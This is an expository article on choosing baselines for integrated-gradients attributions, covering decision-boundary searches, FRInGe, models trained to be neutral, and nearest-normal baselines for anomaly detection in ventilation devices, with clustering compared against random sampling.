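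1. Start from a data point and compute the model's probability for each class.
2. Pick a random example of the less probable class.
3. Move towards that example by a fraction equal to the gap between the model's probability and 0.5.
4. Repeat until the probability is 0.5, within a chosen tolerance.

At a probability of 0.9, for instance, the point moves 40 per cent of the way towards an example of the other class. If the probability of the original class then drops to 0.3, the point next moves 20 per cent of the way towards an example of the original class. An optional factor shrinks the steps over time to stop the search from cycling. Many runs produce a sample of points on the boundary, and the user picks the one closest to the input being explained.

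Closeness matters because a path from a distant boundary point can cross the boundary again and accumulate large gradients there that have little to do with the explained input. A path from the nearest boundary point cannot cross the boundary again, since any crossing would be a nearer boundary point.

Using the nearest boundary point as the baseline also tends to make every attribution positive, which Morasso and colleagues count as an advantage. The line from that point to the explained input is perpendicular to the boundary, and so is the gradient at that point. For each feature, the gradient and the change from baseline to input therefore have the same sign, and their product is positive as long as the gradient keeps roughly the same direction along the path.

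In the lending model, income gets 80 per cent of the total attribution and debt gets 20 per cent for every applicant, because the shares depend only on the squares of the coefficients, 2² and 1². Someone who qualified despite heavy debts gets the same percentages as someone who qualified partly because they had none. The baseline moves with the applicant, so the shares reflect only the direction of the boundary and don't show what is unusual about a particular application.

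Morasso and colleagues recommend examining the averaged gradient and the distance from the baseline separately, partly because signs matter in medicine. A doctor may need to know whether a larger hippocampus, the brain region in the researchers' example, points towards health or Alzheimer's disease. In the lending model, the averaged gradient for debt is −1, which correctly shows that debt lowers the score. It does not show how much this applicant's debts lower their score compared with an average applicant's. Measuring that requires a different baseline.

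All the evidence for the method comes from synthetic data. Morasso and colleagues used two datasets with two features, one with three, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. On the two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a tool that computes boundaries exactly in two dimensions. On the others, a second tool, DeepView, also placed the points between the classes. These checks show that the search finds the boundary, but they do not test whether the explanations are better. The researchers treat mixed signs as a symptom of a bad baseline, yet the −2 for debt in the first row of the table is a correct answer to a reasonable question. They acknowledge the reliance on synthetic data and plan to test on biomedical data.

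### Averaging over neutral inputs

Another way to handle many neutral inputs is to average the attributions over a collection of them. This resembles Expected Gradients, except that every baseline has the same score, so the attributions add up to the explained input's score minus the neutral value.

The average still depends on how much weight each neutral input gets. In the lending model, equal weight on (0, 0) and (1, 2) gives attributions of 5 to income and −1 to debt, while equal weight on (1, 2) and (3, 6) gives 2 and 2. Weighting neutral inputs by how common they are in the data would be a sensible default, since it would give little weight to an applicant with debts six standard deviations above average. But an accurate classifier may assign very few real inputs a probability near 0.5.

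### FRInGe: a reference made of probabilities

In *FRInGe* (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients), Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) specify a target prediction in advance instead of a baseline input. The target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C. The method builds its path by starting at the explained input and gradually changing it until the model's prediction is close to uniform.

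It first plans a route through the possible predictions. The square roots of a set of probabilities have squares that add up to 1, so they form a point on a sphere of radius 1. The planned route is the shortest arc on this sphere from the current prediction p₀ to the uniform prediction q:

s(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) · √p₀ + sin(αθ) · √q] / sin θ

Here θ is the angle between the two points, α runs from 0 to 1, and squaring the entries of s(α) turns them back into probabilities. For a two-class prediction of 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway point is about 0.72 and 0.28.

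The method then looks for inputs that produce these predictions. At each step, it estimates how small changes to the pixels would alter all the class probabilities, and chooses a change that brings the prediction closer to the next point on the route. Separate limits keep the probabilities and the pixels from changing too much in a single step. The attributions are the gradients added up along this path, with the sign reversed because the path leads away from the explained input.

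This method still has a baseline, the input where the path ends, and completeness holds relative to that input. It may not be neutral. Without the limit on pixel changes, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the final prediction and a uniform one was 0.148 on ResNet-18 but 2.435 on ResNet-50. A divergence of 2.435 corresponds to a prediction spread evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes. The limit made the path integral more accurate but tended to increase the divergence.

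Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six classifiers. A map scores higher on one of their measures when the share of attribution in the restored pixels matches the share of the model's confidence that returns with them. FRInGe had the highest average score of eleven methods on this measure for five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients. A method that uses a path of blurred images did best on ordinary insertion and deletion tests, perhaps because those tests also used blurring. FRInGe changes the path as well as the baseline, so its gains cannot be credited to the baseline's neutrality alone. It also took 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

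A faster version, FRInGe-B, treats all classes other than the explained one as a single class. Its reference gives the explained class a probability of 1/C, or 0.001 for ImageNet. An input could meet this target for "camera" without leaving the model undecided, because the model could still be almost certain that the input shows a tripod.

### Neutral inputs that still show the object

An optimised baseline can be neutral for the model and still look almost identical to the input being explained. Adversarial examples, such as the microscope photograph imperceptibly altered to score zero for "elephant", show how easily this can happen. If the baseline shows the whole object, most of the differences xᵢ − x'ᵢ are tiny, and the attributions reflect the alteration more than the object.

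Martino and Tschiatschek show this with a photograph classified by ResNet-18. When they used plain gradients to follow the planned predictions, the entropy changed substantially while the image still looked much like the original, and the attribution map was speckled. When they instead measured distance by the change in predictions, the entropy rose more smoothly, but the map was still speckled.

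Their remedy is to penalise roughness, both in each change to the image and in the image itself. With both penalties, the average score on ResNet-18 rose from 0.399 to 0.597, but each version had its own tuned settings, so smoothing may not account for the whole gain. The penalties rely on people's knowledge that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, which weakens the original argument that the model alone should determine the baseline. Data without neighbouring pixels, such as patient records, would need a different rule.

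Tan argues that the maximum entropy baseline reflects relationships between features because it comes from a model that has learned them from the data. But adversarial examples also come from trained models, so this does not rule out artefacts. Informed Baseline Search is better protected against them, since every step moves towards a real example and the result is always a blend of data points. However, this protection conflicts with the aim of finding the nearest neutral input. For an image classifier, that input may well be an adversarially altered copy of the image being explained, and a more thorough search would be more likely to find it.

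### Training the model to be neutral

If the model's developers choose the baseline before training, they can train the model to make a neutral prediction on it. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues did this in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), with networks that predict whether a molecule binds to a protein. Their baseline was an input with every atom and atom-pair feature set to zero. They wanted it to be uninformative and neutral, and found that they had to add it to the training data to get a neutral prediction.

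Each training batch contained 99 examples: 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the all-zero molecule labelled as binding, and 33 copies labelled as not binding. For two identical inputs with opposite labels, the usual training loss is −log p − log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of binding. This is smallest at p = 0.5, so the networks learned to output 0.5 for the all-zero molecule.

This baseline avoids several of the problems above. It contains no atoms, so information is absent, and it needs no search that could introduce artefacts. It also appeared many times in training, although most points on the path from it to a real molecule are still unlike the training data.

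The networks still classified well after this training. McCloskey and colleagues labelled molecules according to 16 artificial rules, such as "contains fluoride and a carbonyl group", and the networks predicted most of these labels almost perfectly. For simple rules, the attributions picked out the right atoms. For more complex rules, they often highlighted the wrong ones, and the researchers used these apparent errors to find molecules that fooled the networks. In one case, the network gave a 0.97 probability of binding to a molecule with all three chemical groups that its rule required. After the researchers changed atoms with misplaced attributions, the molecule still satisfied the rule but the probability fell to 0.20, so the attributions had exposed a real fault in the network. These experiments used only one baseline, however, so we cannot tell how much its neutrality helped.

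The approach also took up two-thirds of every training batch, and it cannot help someone explain a finished model that they cannot retrain. It assumes one meaning of neutral, an output of 0.5. In a second dataset, only 934 of 15,224 molecules (about 6 per cent) counted as binding, but the researchers again trained the network to output 0.5 for the all-zero molecule.

Once a model has been trained, a baseline that is both neutral and realistic can be hard to find. The better a classifier separates two groups, the fewer real examples lie near its decision boundary. In the simulations by Morasso and colleagues, the boundary points fell in the gaps between clusters, where the model had little data to learn from. If the clusters were a machine's normal and faulty states, a neutral baseline would describe a condition in which the machine might never run. An engineer might prefer to compare a fault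 with a reading that the model confidently classifies as normal.

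## When should the baseline come from data the model is confident about?

Anomaly detection finds observations that do not fit a system's normal behaviour, such as readings from a failing machine. A detector gives each observation a score F(x), where 1 means normal and 0 means anomalous. People most want explanations for the anomalies, which have scores near 0.

Explaining an anomaly with a baseline that the model confidently scores as normal reverses the usual advice. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a near-zero baseline score for explaining inputs with high scores. Suppose a model scores normal data near 1 and an anomaly at 0.02. With a baseline that scores 0, the attributions sum to only 0.02, so they explain almost nothing. With a baseline that scores 0.99, they sum to −0.97, which is the whole drop from a normal score to an anomalous one. A neutral baseline at 0.5 would account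 for about half of that drop.

One could instead explain the anomaly score, 1 − F(x), which is near 0 for a normal reading, so the rule about near-zero baselines holds again. But the original advice was also to use a baseline with no signal, and an input with no signal is rarely normal. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, give the example of a photograph of wire mesh with a bent wire. Filling the damaged area with average pixel values removes the bent wire but leaves a patch with no mesh, which the detector may also score as anomalous. A normal baseline therefore has to show mesh in that area.

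### Training a detector without examples of faults

Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, applied this idea to heating and ventilation devices in office buildings. The devices report between 4 and 20 measurements every five to ten minutes. They have at least two modes, meaning separate dense groups of readings: a comfort mode with tight temperature limits for working hours, and an eco mode with looser limits for the rest of the time. Nobody had a comprehensive set of labelled faults to train on, so Sipple made artificial ones:

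1. Collect a large number of observed readings and label them all normal. A few will be undetected faults, but faults are rare.
2. Generate artificial readings by drawing each feature uniformly from its observed range, extended slightly at both ends. Label them all anomalous.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.

Some artificial readings will look normal by chance and get the wrong label, but this becomes rare as the number of features grows. Suppose there are two modes, each spanning a third of the range of every feature. With three features, the modes fill 2/27 of the space, so about 7 per cent of the artificial readings get the wrong label. With 16 features, the share is about one in 21 million.

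Sipple tested the detectors on 60,425 readings from 15 ventilation devices and scored them by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random normal reading above a random anomalous one. The neural network scored 93 per cent and a random forest 95 per cent, while the best of four rival methods scored 80 per cent. Integrated gradients requires a model with gradients, so Sipple used the neural network for the explanations.

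### Comparing an anomaly with the nearest normal reading

To explain an anomaly x, Sipple first collects a baseline set of training readings with F ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. The baseline x' is the reading in this set closest to x in Euclidean distance. Users must first put the features on a common scale, or the feature with the largest numbers would dominate the distance.

The method then integrates the gradients from the anomaly to the baseline, which gives ordinary integrated gradients with the sign reversed. A positive attribution means moving the feature to its baseline value, along with the others, makes the reading look more normal. The attributions add up to F(x') − F(x), which is close to 1 for a clear anomaly. For a borderline reading that scores 0.3 and a baseline that scores 0.99, they add up to 0.69.

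The baseline should be the nearest normal reading because a device can be normal in several ways. Suppose a room is normally at 22°C with 80 per cent airflow by day, and at 17°C with 20 per cent airflow by night. One night the temperature is 17°C but the airflow is 45 per cent. The nearest normal reading is the night-time one, which has the same temperature, so airflow gets all the attribution. A daytime baseline would also give some attribution to temperature, and a technician might investigate a temperature that was normal for the night.

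Features that match the baseline get zero attribution. This is a weakness of black baselines, but it is usually what a technician wants when the baseline comes from normal operation, because a matching feature then has a value that occurs normally.

Sipple demonstrated the method on artificial data with 16 features and two modes, using r = 2 artificial readings for each real one and ε = 0.01. The attributions were close to zero for a normal reading, and in a reading with three anomalous features, those three received most of the attribution. The modes were well separated and the example covers only two readings, so this only checks that the method works in a simple case.

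### Showing the technician what to expect

The baseline also shows the technician what values the device would normally have. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, followed a ventilation device after its hot water supply began to cool at 11:40. At 11:54 the hot water valve had 74 per cent of the attribution, and the display showed that it was 100 per cent open, against an expected 50 per cent. By 12:24 the airflow had risen to 1.2, against an expected 0.5, and the valve had 43 per cent of the attribution and the airflow 41 per cent.

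The valve and the airflow were both compensating for the cold water, so neither was the original fault. The attributions identified which measurements had moved away from normal, but the technician still had to work out why. Sipple and Youssef recommend looking at the earliest anomalous readings, before the device's reactions obscure the cause.

An expected value of 50 per cent comes from one past reading. Another normal reading might have had 40 or 60, so 50 per cent is not necessarily the correct setting. The advantage of using a single reading instead of an average is that all its values occurred together.

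Two normal readings can be equally close to an anomaly but give opposite explanations when used as baselines. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 22°C but the room stays at 17°C. Past readings include rooms set to 22°C that were at 22°C, and rooms set to 17°C that were at 17°C. Both are five degrees from the anomaly. The first baseline gives all the attribution to the room temperature, and the second gives it all to the setting. Sipple and Youssef accept both answers as valid in a similar case. But a technician knows that a person chose the setting, so only the first answer helps with the repair. Euclidean distance does not account for this because it treats every feature as equally open to change.

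### What the confidence threshold keeps

The confident region is the part of input space where F(x) ≥ 1 − ε. To see which readings it contains, consider what score an ideal classifier would give. Let p be the density of real readings at a point, u the density of artificial ones, and r the number of artificial readings for each real one. Near that point, real and artificial readings occur in the proportion p to r·u, so the probability that a reading is real is

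F = p / (p + r·u)

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, in *Density Level Detection is Classification*, derived an equivalent formula and proved that separating the two groups of readings amounts to finding where the density of real data exceeds a chosen level. A threshold on the score is therefore a threshold on density. Rearranging F ≥ 1 − ε gives

p ≥ r·u·(1 − ε)/ε

Suppose a device with three sensors runs in one mode for 22 hours a day and in another for 2 hours. Each mode spans a sixth of the range of every sensor, so it fills 1/216 of the space. If readings are spread evenly within each mode and u = 1, the common mode has a density of 216 × 22/24 = 198, and the rare mode has a density of 216 × 2/24 = 18.

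| Artificial readings per real one (r) | Score of the common mode | Score of the rare mode |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

With r = 2 and ε = 0.01, the settings in Sipple's demonstration, a reading needs a density of at least 198 to qualify as a baseline. The common mode just qualifies, and the rare mode contributes no baselines. A technician investigating a fault in the rare mode would get a comparison with the wrong mode, however carefully the software sampled the remaining readings. With ε = 0.1, the required density falls to 18 and both modes qualify.

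The other rows show that the density required by a given ε depends on the ratio r. Sipple's best ratios on benchmark datasets ranged from 30 to 60. At r = 30, an ε of 0.01 requires a density of 2,970, which neither mode reaches. The rare mode scores below 0.5, so the detector would classify the device as faulty for two hours a day. Sipple warns that too many artificial readings can cause this kind of problem when there are few features.

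The ideal formula is more reassuring when there are many features. If two equally common modes each span a third of the range of each of 16 features, each has a density of about 21 million. Even a mode eleven times sparser would score almost exactly 1 at r = 2, so a tolerance of 0.01 would not remove it. However, a trained network may be far from this ideal. Sipple's demonstration had at most 5,250 artificial readings to cover the 16-dimensional space, so most of the space was empty. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that filling a high-dimensional space properly would take a massive number of such points.

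Sipple found that suitable ratios did not seem to grow exponentially with the number of features. This is encouraging for fault detection, which only requires normal readings to score higher than anomalous ones. Choosing baselines with a fixed threshold is harder because it also depends on the exact scores of different normal modes. Those scores may reflect how the network interpolates between training points as much as how common each mode is.

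The formula also assumes that the artificial readings are uniformly distributed. For developers who have examples of real anomalies, *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes using the density of those anomalies instead. A high score would then mean that normal readings greatly outnumber known faults at that point. A rare normal mode that resembles no known fault could therefore score higher than a common one that resembles many.

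Sipple advises making ε large enough to cover all the high-confidence normal regions, but gives no formula for choosing it. In a plot of readings from 36 ventilation devices, Sipple and Youssef used a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 reduces the required density by a factor of 11 for any r. The simplest check is to count how many readings from each known mode pass the threshold. If a mode is missing, ε needs to be larger.

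One drawback of a larger ε is that it admits readings from the edges of modes, and perhaps some undetected faults from the training data. The nearest-reading rule makes this worse, because it tends to pick a reading on the edge that faces the anomaly. If a valve is normally about 50 per cent open but occasionally reaches 80, an anomaly at 100 may get 80 as its expected value, which understates how unusual it is. Even if a rare mode passes the threshold, random sampling may still miss it. Sipple and Youssef propose a clustering algorithm to prevent this.

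### Tests against technicians' judgements

Sipple and Youssef compared integrated gradients with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by replacing different combinations of features, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the detector's scores around the explained input. For each anomaly, experts marked the features relevant to diagnosing the fault, and each marked feature received an equal share of a total of 1. The attribution error is the average absolute difference between a method's attributions and these shares.

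| Data | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation device, 406 anomalous readings | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Aircraft engine, 448 anomalous readings | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

Integrated gradients had the lowest error on both datasets, and the differences were statistically significant. But the readings come from only two faults, a failing temperature sensor and a failing fuel pump. Hundreds of readings from one fault are much weaker evidence than they would be if each came from a different fault.

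The errors are also larger than they look, because the measure averages over all the features, many of them irrelevant. The ventilation data has 12 features, so an error of 7.5 per cent means that the differences add up to 0.9. If the attributions total 1, about 45 per cent of the attribution would have to move to other features to match the experts' shares. For the aircraft data, with 16 features, it would be 48 per cent. Some of this may be disagreement about how to divide credit among the relevant features, since the equal shares were chosen for convenience. Even so, an explanation that gave every feature zero would have had an error of 8.3 per cent on the ventilation data and 6.3 per cent on the aircraft data, only slightly worse than integrated gradients.

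A second test used 53 ventilation devices that technicians had repaired. For 51 of them, the attributions identified at least one measurement associated with the faulty part. The other two had been repaired long after the fault began. This test covers many more faults than the first and is closer to practical use. However, the standard was lenient because one relevant measurement was enough, and the researchers did not report how often SHAP or LIME would have met it.

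Both tests evaluate explanation methods, not ways of choosing baselines. The researchers never ran integrated gradients with a zero, average or randomly chosen normal baseline on the same anomalies, so the advantage over SHAP and LIME could come from the nearest normal baseline, from integrating along a path, or from both. Sipple and Youssef call for more work on how accurate and important the normal baseline is.

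The live system monitored over 15,000 devices in 145 buildings, and more than 44 per cent of the anomalies it flagged led to a call for technician support. That figure measures how well the detector finds faults, so it leaves the same question open. Most of the other anomalies came from unusual places such as laboratories and unoccupied areas. These may be rare but normal conditions to which the detector gave low scores, in which case they would be missing from the baseline set too.

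### When the nearest reading is a poor comparison

Tritscher and colleagues compared baselines directly, using integrated gradients to explain photographs of damaged wire mesh and 86 cases of fraud in simulated company accounts. The photographs came with maps of the damage, and experts had marked the suspicious entries in the accounts. The table shows how well the attributions ranked the marked features above the rest, with 100 as a perfect score.

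| Baseline | Fraud | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training data | 78.8 | 64.1 |
| Zeros | 84.4 | 67.5 |
| Nearest normal example | 54.9 | 70.5 |

Of these three baselines, the nearest normal example did best on the photographs and by far the worst on fraud. Its fraud score was close to the 52.3 from multiplying each input by random noise. SHAP also did worse on fraud with the nearest normal example, scoring 56.0 compared with 82.1 with zeros, so the problem is not specific to integrated gradients. Altered copies of the explained input scored highest on both datasets, but in the photographs the damage was still visible in the baseline.

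This experiment shows that a real, normal and nearby baseline can give poor attributions. It was not an exact test of Sipple's method, because the detectors worked differently and the researchers chose baselines from all the normal training examples without first removing those with low confidence.

One likely reason is how distance works in data with many features. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, point out that Euclidean distance treats all sensors alike, so fluctuations in irrelevant ones can determine which reading is nearest. The faulty sensor also affects which reading is nearest. If a valve sticks fully open on a mild day, the nearest normal reading might come from a cold day when the valve was correctly fully open. The valve would then match its baseline and get no attribution, and the weather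 would get it instead.

Mishra and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the sensor under examination when they search for similar normal readings. For the valve, they would look for days with similar weather and room temperatures, then see how far open the valve was. They repeat this for each sensor. They also compress the readings into a short list of numbers before measuring distance, which worked better in their tests than using the raw readings. In one example, randomly chosen normal readings led to several false alarms, while matched readings singled out one sensor.

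In tests on attacks against a water treatment plant with 51 sensors, the full method placed an average of 54 per cent of the attacked sensors among its top three, compared with 39 per cent for the best rival. The method measures how the detector's score changes when one sensor's values are replaced, and does not integrate gradients, so the result does not show how much integrated gradients would gain. The matching rule could still select baselines for integrated gradients, but each sensor would have its own baseline and the attributions would no longer satisfy completeness.

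### Models that predict a quantity

Baselines from data the model is confident about suit detectors whose score measures how normal an input is. Some systems instead predict a quantity, such as a building's energy use, and raise an alarm when the measured value y is far from the prediction f(x). *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) argues that integrated gradients cannot explain such an alarm, because it explains the change in the prediction between baseline and input, not the gap between the prediction and the measurement. Using f(x) − y as the score does not help, because subtracting a fixed y leaves every gradient with respect to x unchanged. The attributions are therefore the same whether the building used slightly too much energy or ten times too much.

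This objection does not apply to Sipple's detector, whose score itself falls when a reading becomes anomalous. Idé and Abe's other objection, which does apply, is that they consider dependence on a baseline a major limit on the method's practical use for anomalies, partly because data with several modes may have no clear default. Choosing the nearest confident reading as the baseline addresses this by selecting a mode for each anomaly, but users need the training data to do it. Idé and Abe designed their own method for users without that data. It looks for the correction to each input that would make the measured value most likely under the model.

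## How does clustering confident data compare with sampling it at random?

An anomaly's attributions can depend entirely on which mode its baseline comes from, much as they did on the choice of reading in the thermostat example. Sipple and Youssef illustrate this with a two-feature anomaly equally far from two modes. Its attributions are [0, 1] against a baseline in one mode and [1, 0] against one in the other.

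If the baseline set has readings from only one of these modes, the user loses a valid alternative explanation. This is worse when the missing mode is the closer one, because the user then gets a comparison with the wrong mode.

The simplest way to build a baseline set is to sample at random from the readings that the detector confidently scores as normal. Sipple and Youssef propose clustering these readings first and sampling from each cluster, so that the set includes rare modes as well as common ones.

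### The clustering algorithm

The algorithm takes the training readings, with all features on a common scale, and a trained detector F. The user also chooses the tolerance ε and n, the maximum number of baselines per cluster.

1. Keep the readings with F(x) > 1 − ε.
2. Group them into clusters by Euclidean distance. Ideally, each cluster is one mode.
3. Draw up to n readings at random from each cluster.
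4. Combine the draws into one baseline set.

The baseline for each anomaly is still the nearest reading in the set.

Any clustering method would work in the second step, but Sipple and Youssef recommend DBSCAN, which finds dense regions separated by sparser ones. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A reading with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core reading, and core readings within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Chains of core readings can therefore form clusters of any shape. Any other reading joins a cluster if it is within the radius of a core reading, and otherwise DBSCAN labels it as noise. Software often calls the radius "eps", but it is unrelated to the tolerance ε.

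DBSCAN suits this task because users often don't know how many modes a system has, and the modes may have irregular shapes. It also copes with stray readings. Filtering the data by detector score before clustering helps too. A device that changes mode may produce a few readings in between, which could link two clusters into one. These readings lie in sparse regions, so the detector should give most of them low scores, and the threshold then removes them.

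### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of data points in the confident region that lie within a stated distance δ of some baseline in the set:

coverage = (confident readings within δ of a baseline) / (all confident readings)

Suppose there are 1,000 confident readings, 950 in a common mode and 50 in a rare one. If 900 of the common readings and none of the rare ones lie within δ of a baseline, coverage is 90 per cent.

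The result depends on the distance δ, since a single baseline covers everything if δ is large enough. At the least, δ should be smaller than the gap between modes, or a baseline in one mode could count as covering another.

Overall coverage can also be high when a mode is missing. In this example, a set with no baselines in the rare mode can still reach 95 per cent. A set with baselines in both modes would be more useful for explaining faults, but it might score lower because it covers the common mode more thinly. It is therefore better to calculate coverage separately for each known mode and look at the lowest figure.

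### How often random sampling misses a mode

If a mode contains a share q of the confident readings, a random sample of m independent draws misses it entirely with probability (1 − q)^m. If a mode has 5 per cent of the readings, a sample of 20 includes one of them on average, but about 36 per cent of such samples (0.95²⁰) include none.

| Mode's share of confident readings | Chance that 20 draws miss it | Draws needed to cut that chance below 5% |
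|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by the mode's share, and it rises if there are several rare modes. With one common mode and four rare ones of 5 per cent each, 20 draws include all four rare modes 15 per cent of the time. It takes 86 draws to reduce the chance of missing at least one of them to below 5 per cent.

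If clustering finds a mode, one draw from its cluster is enough to include it, however rare it is. Suppose three modes hold 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the readings, and clustering is used to draw ten baselines from each, for a total of 30. A random set of 30 contains an average of 24 readings from the largest mode and 1.5 from the smallest, and 21 per cent of such sets contain none from the smallest. It would take 200 random draws to get an average of ten readings from the smallest mode, and about 160 of those draws would come from the largest.

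### The published comparison

Sipple and Youssef compared the two approaches on readings from 36 ventilation devices. Each reading consisted of the temperature of the air leaving the device, the room temperature and how far the hot water valve was open. Both approaches used the same readings and detector, and drew baselines only from readings that scored at least 0.9. Clustering produced less than half as many baselines as what they call naive sampling, and they judged that the clustered baselines covered the high-confidence regions much better.

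The evidence for this is a set of scatter plots, which show the measurements two at a time. Sipple and Youssef did not calculate coverage at any distance, so we know the direction of the difference but not its size. They also did not repeat the sampling. Whether one random sample misses a mode depends on chance, as the calculation above shows, so a proper test would draw many samples of each kind and report how often each kind missed one. They did not compare the attribution errors of the two sets either.

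It is also unclear how they drew the naive set. They attribute the approach to Sipple's 2020 paper, but that paper keeps every training reading above the threshold and describes no random draw. A set of every confident reading has perfect coverage, so no smaller set could cover the region better. The naive set in the plots must therefore have been a subset, presumably a random one.

### Keeping every confident reading

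A smaller set may not be necessary if one only needs to find the nearest baseline. Sipple notes that the search time grows in proportion to the number of baselines, but each distance takes little computation. Even if all 60,425 readings in Sipple's building data were baselines, with seven features each, the search would take about 420,000 subtractions and as many multiplications. That is modest compared with computing 2,000 gradients, as Sipple did for each explanation in a demonstration on artificial data. The number of baselines matters much more when one averages attributions over the whole set, because each baseline then needs its own path of gradients.

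A smaller set can still give more typical expected values, because the nearest-reading rule tends to pick readings at the edge of a mode, and that edge becomes more extreme as the set grows. Suppose a valve's normal opening follows a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 50 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 points. For an anomaly that differs only in having its valve 100 per cent open, the expected value will be about the highest normal reading in the set, which is usually close to 88 per cent for the full set of 10,000 readings and about 65 per cent for ten draws.

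The smaller set also has a drawback, because the expected value depends on which ten readings the software draws. In this example, it typically varies by about 6 percentage points from one set to another. Users can get the same explanation for the same anomaly every time by saving the baseline set instead of drawing a new one.

### Random and clustered baselines in other tests

Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, tried both random and clustered baselines on a network that predicts RNA splicing. In splicing, a cell removes some segments of the RNA it has copied from a gene and joins the rest, called exons, together. Some exons appear in the final RNA in every tissue, while others appear only in certain tissues. The researchers wanted to know which features of the genetic sequence explain why brain cells treat certain exons differently.

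They took their baselines from exons that every tissue keeps, and chose them in four ways:

- The random method draws one or more of these exons.
- The k-means method divides the exons into k clusters and uses the average of each cluster as a baseline. Three to five clusters were enough.
- The median method calculates the median of all the exons and uses the real ones closest to it.
- The close method uses exons near the one they are explaining, but discards the very closest in case it is an outlier.

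Jha and colleagues grouped 1,357 features into 781 sets of related features and counted how many sets had significantly larger attributions for the brain-specific exons than for a random mixture of exons. With a straight-line path, 621 sets met this test using the median baseline, more than with any other baseline. No sets met it with an all-zero baseline. With a baseline that represented the average of the data, 73 did. The researchers made that baseline by passing zeros through an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it.

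The gap between 621 and 0 shows how poorly zeros can work on this kind of data, where a zero can mean an exon with no length. It is weak evidence about clustering, though, because finding more features is not necessarily better, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested how well a network could predict splicing from only the features each method had found. All the methods that found more than about 70 to 100 sets did about equally well, so this test could not distinguish among the better baselines either.

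The median did best even though it is not designed to cover different groups of exons. This makes sense because the researchers asked how one whole class of exons differs from another, and a typical member of the second class is a reasonable comparison for that. But a technician with one faulty device needs a comparison with the mode that device should be in, and the median of all normal readings may come from a different mode. Jha and colleagues say that the best method depends on the structure of the data. They also selected baselines by class rather than by the model's confidence, so their study did not directly test Sipple and Youssef's algorithm.

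SHAP averages over a set of baselines called the background. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) warn that drawing this set at random may leave out less common values, and offer k-means centres as an alternative. On a model of Californian house prices, they compared backgrounds made of random draws, 100 k-means centres and all 16,512 training examples. The three gave very similar attributions.

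This is reassuring for methods that average over baselines, but not for methods that use only the nearest one. Suppose a feature gets an attribution of 1 against baselines in a mode with 5 per cent of the data, and 0 against all others. Its average attribution is 0.05, so a sample that misses the mode gives 0, an error of only 0.05. But if that mode is the right comparison for an anomaly, the attribution should be 1, and a baseline set without the mode gives 0. Clustering therefore helps most when each explanation uses a single nearby baseline. When attributions are averaged, drawing equally from each cluster would also give rare modes too much influence unless the user weighted the clusters by size.

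### Cluster centres and cluster members

The k-means method uses the centre of each cluster as a baseline, while Sipple and Youssef sample real data points. A centre is an average, so, like the training mean, it can be an impossible input.

If a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, it uses about 1, 22 and 100 per cent of full power at 20, 60 and 100 per cent of full speed. The centre of these three readings is 60 per cent speed and 41 per cent power. At that speed the fan should use only 22 per cent, so the centre describes a fan with a fault. A detector that has learned the relationship between speed and power may score the centre as anomalous.

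Averages can also go wrong for features such as the hour of the day, which is a number from 0 to 23 in Sipple's building data. If a cluster contained equal numbers of readings from each hour from 19 to 6, its average hour would be 10.5, or 10:30 a.m. The centre would then combine night-time temperatures with a daytime hour. For a feature that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a pump is on, a centre may have an impossible value such as 0.4.

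A member drawn from the cluster avoids these problems and has already passed the confidence threshold. A centre may fail that threshold, so anyone who uses centres should run them through the model first.

Sipple and Youssef also give a psychological argument for using real examples as baselines. Some psychologists think people remember a category as a single prototype, while others think people remember several examples. Sipple and Youssef build their baseline set from examples, which also lets a technician look up when a baseline reading occurred and what else was happening at the time.

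Centres do have the advantage of being stable. If a cluster of 1,000 readings includes a few undetected faults, they barely affect the average, but a random draw could pick one. Using the real reading closest to the centre is a good compromise, and it resembles the median method for exons. However, it gives only one typical reading per cluster, so it covers a long or widely spread cluster less well than several random draws.

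A further drawback of k-means is that a large, spread-out mode can draw all the centres to itself. The method minimises the total squared distance from the readings to their nearest centre, and such a mode contributes much of that total. Suppose 950 readings are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and another 50 are all at 12. With two centres, k-means puts them at about 2.7 and 8.2, and neither represents the rare mode. Here, minimising the total gives the rare mode its own centre only if there are at least five centres. DBSCAN would separate the two modes with any radius below 2 that is large enough to link the readings in the larger mode.

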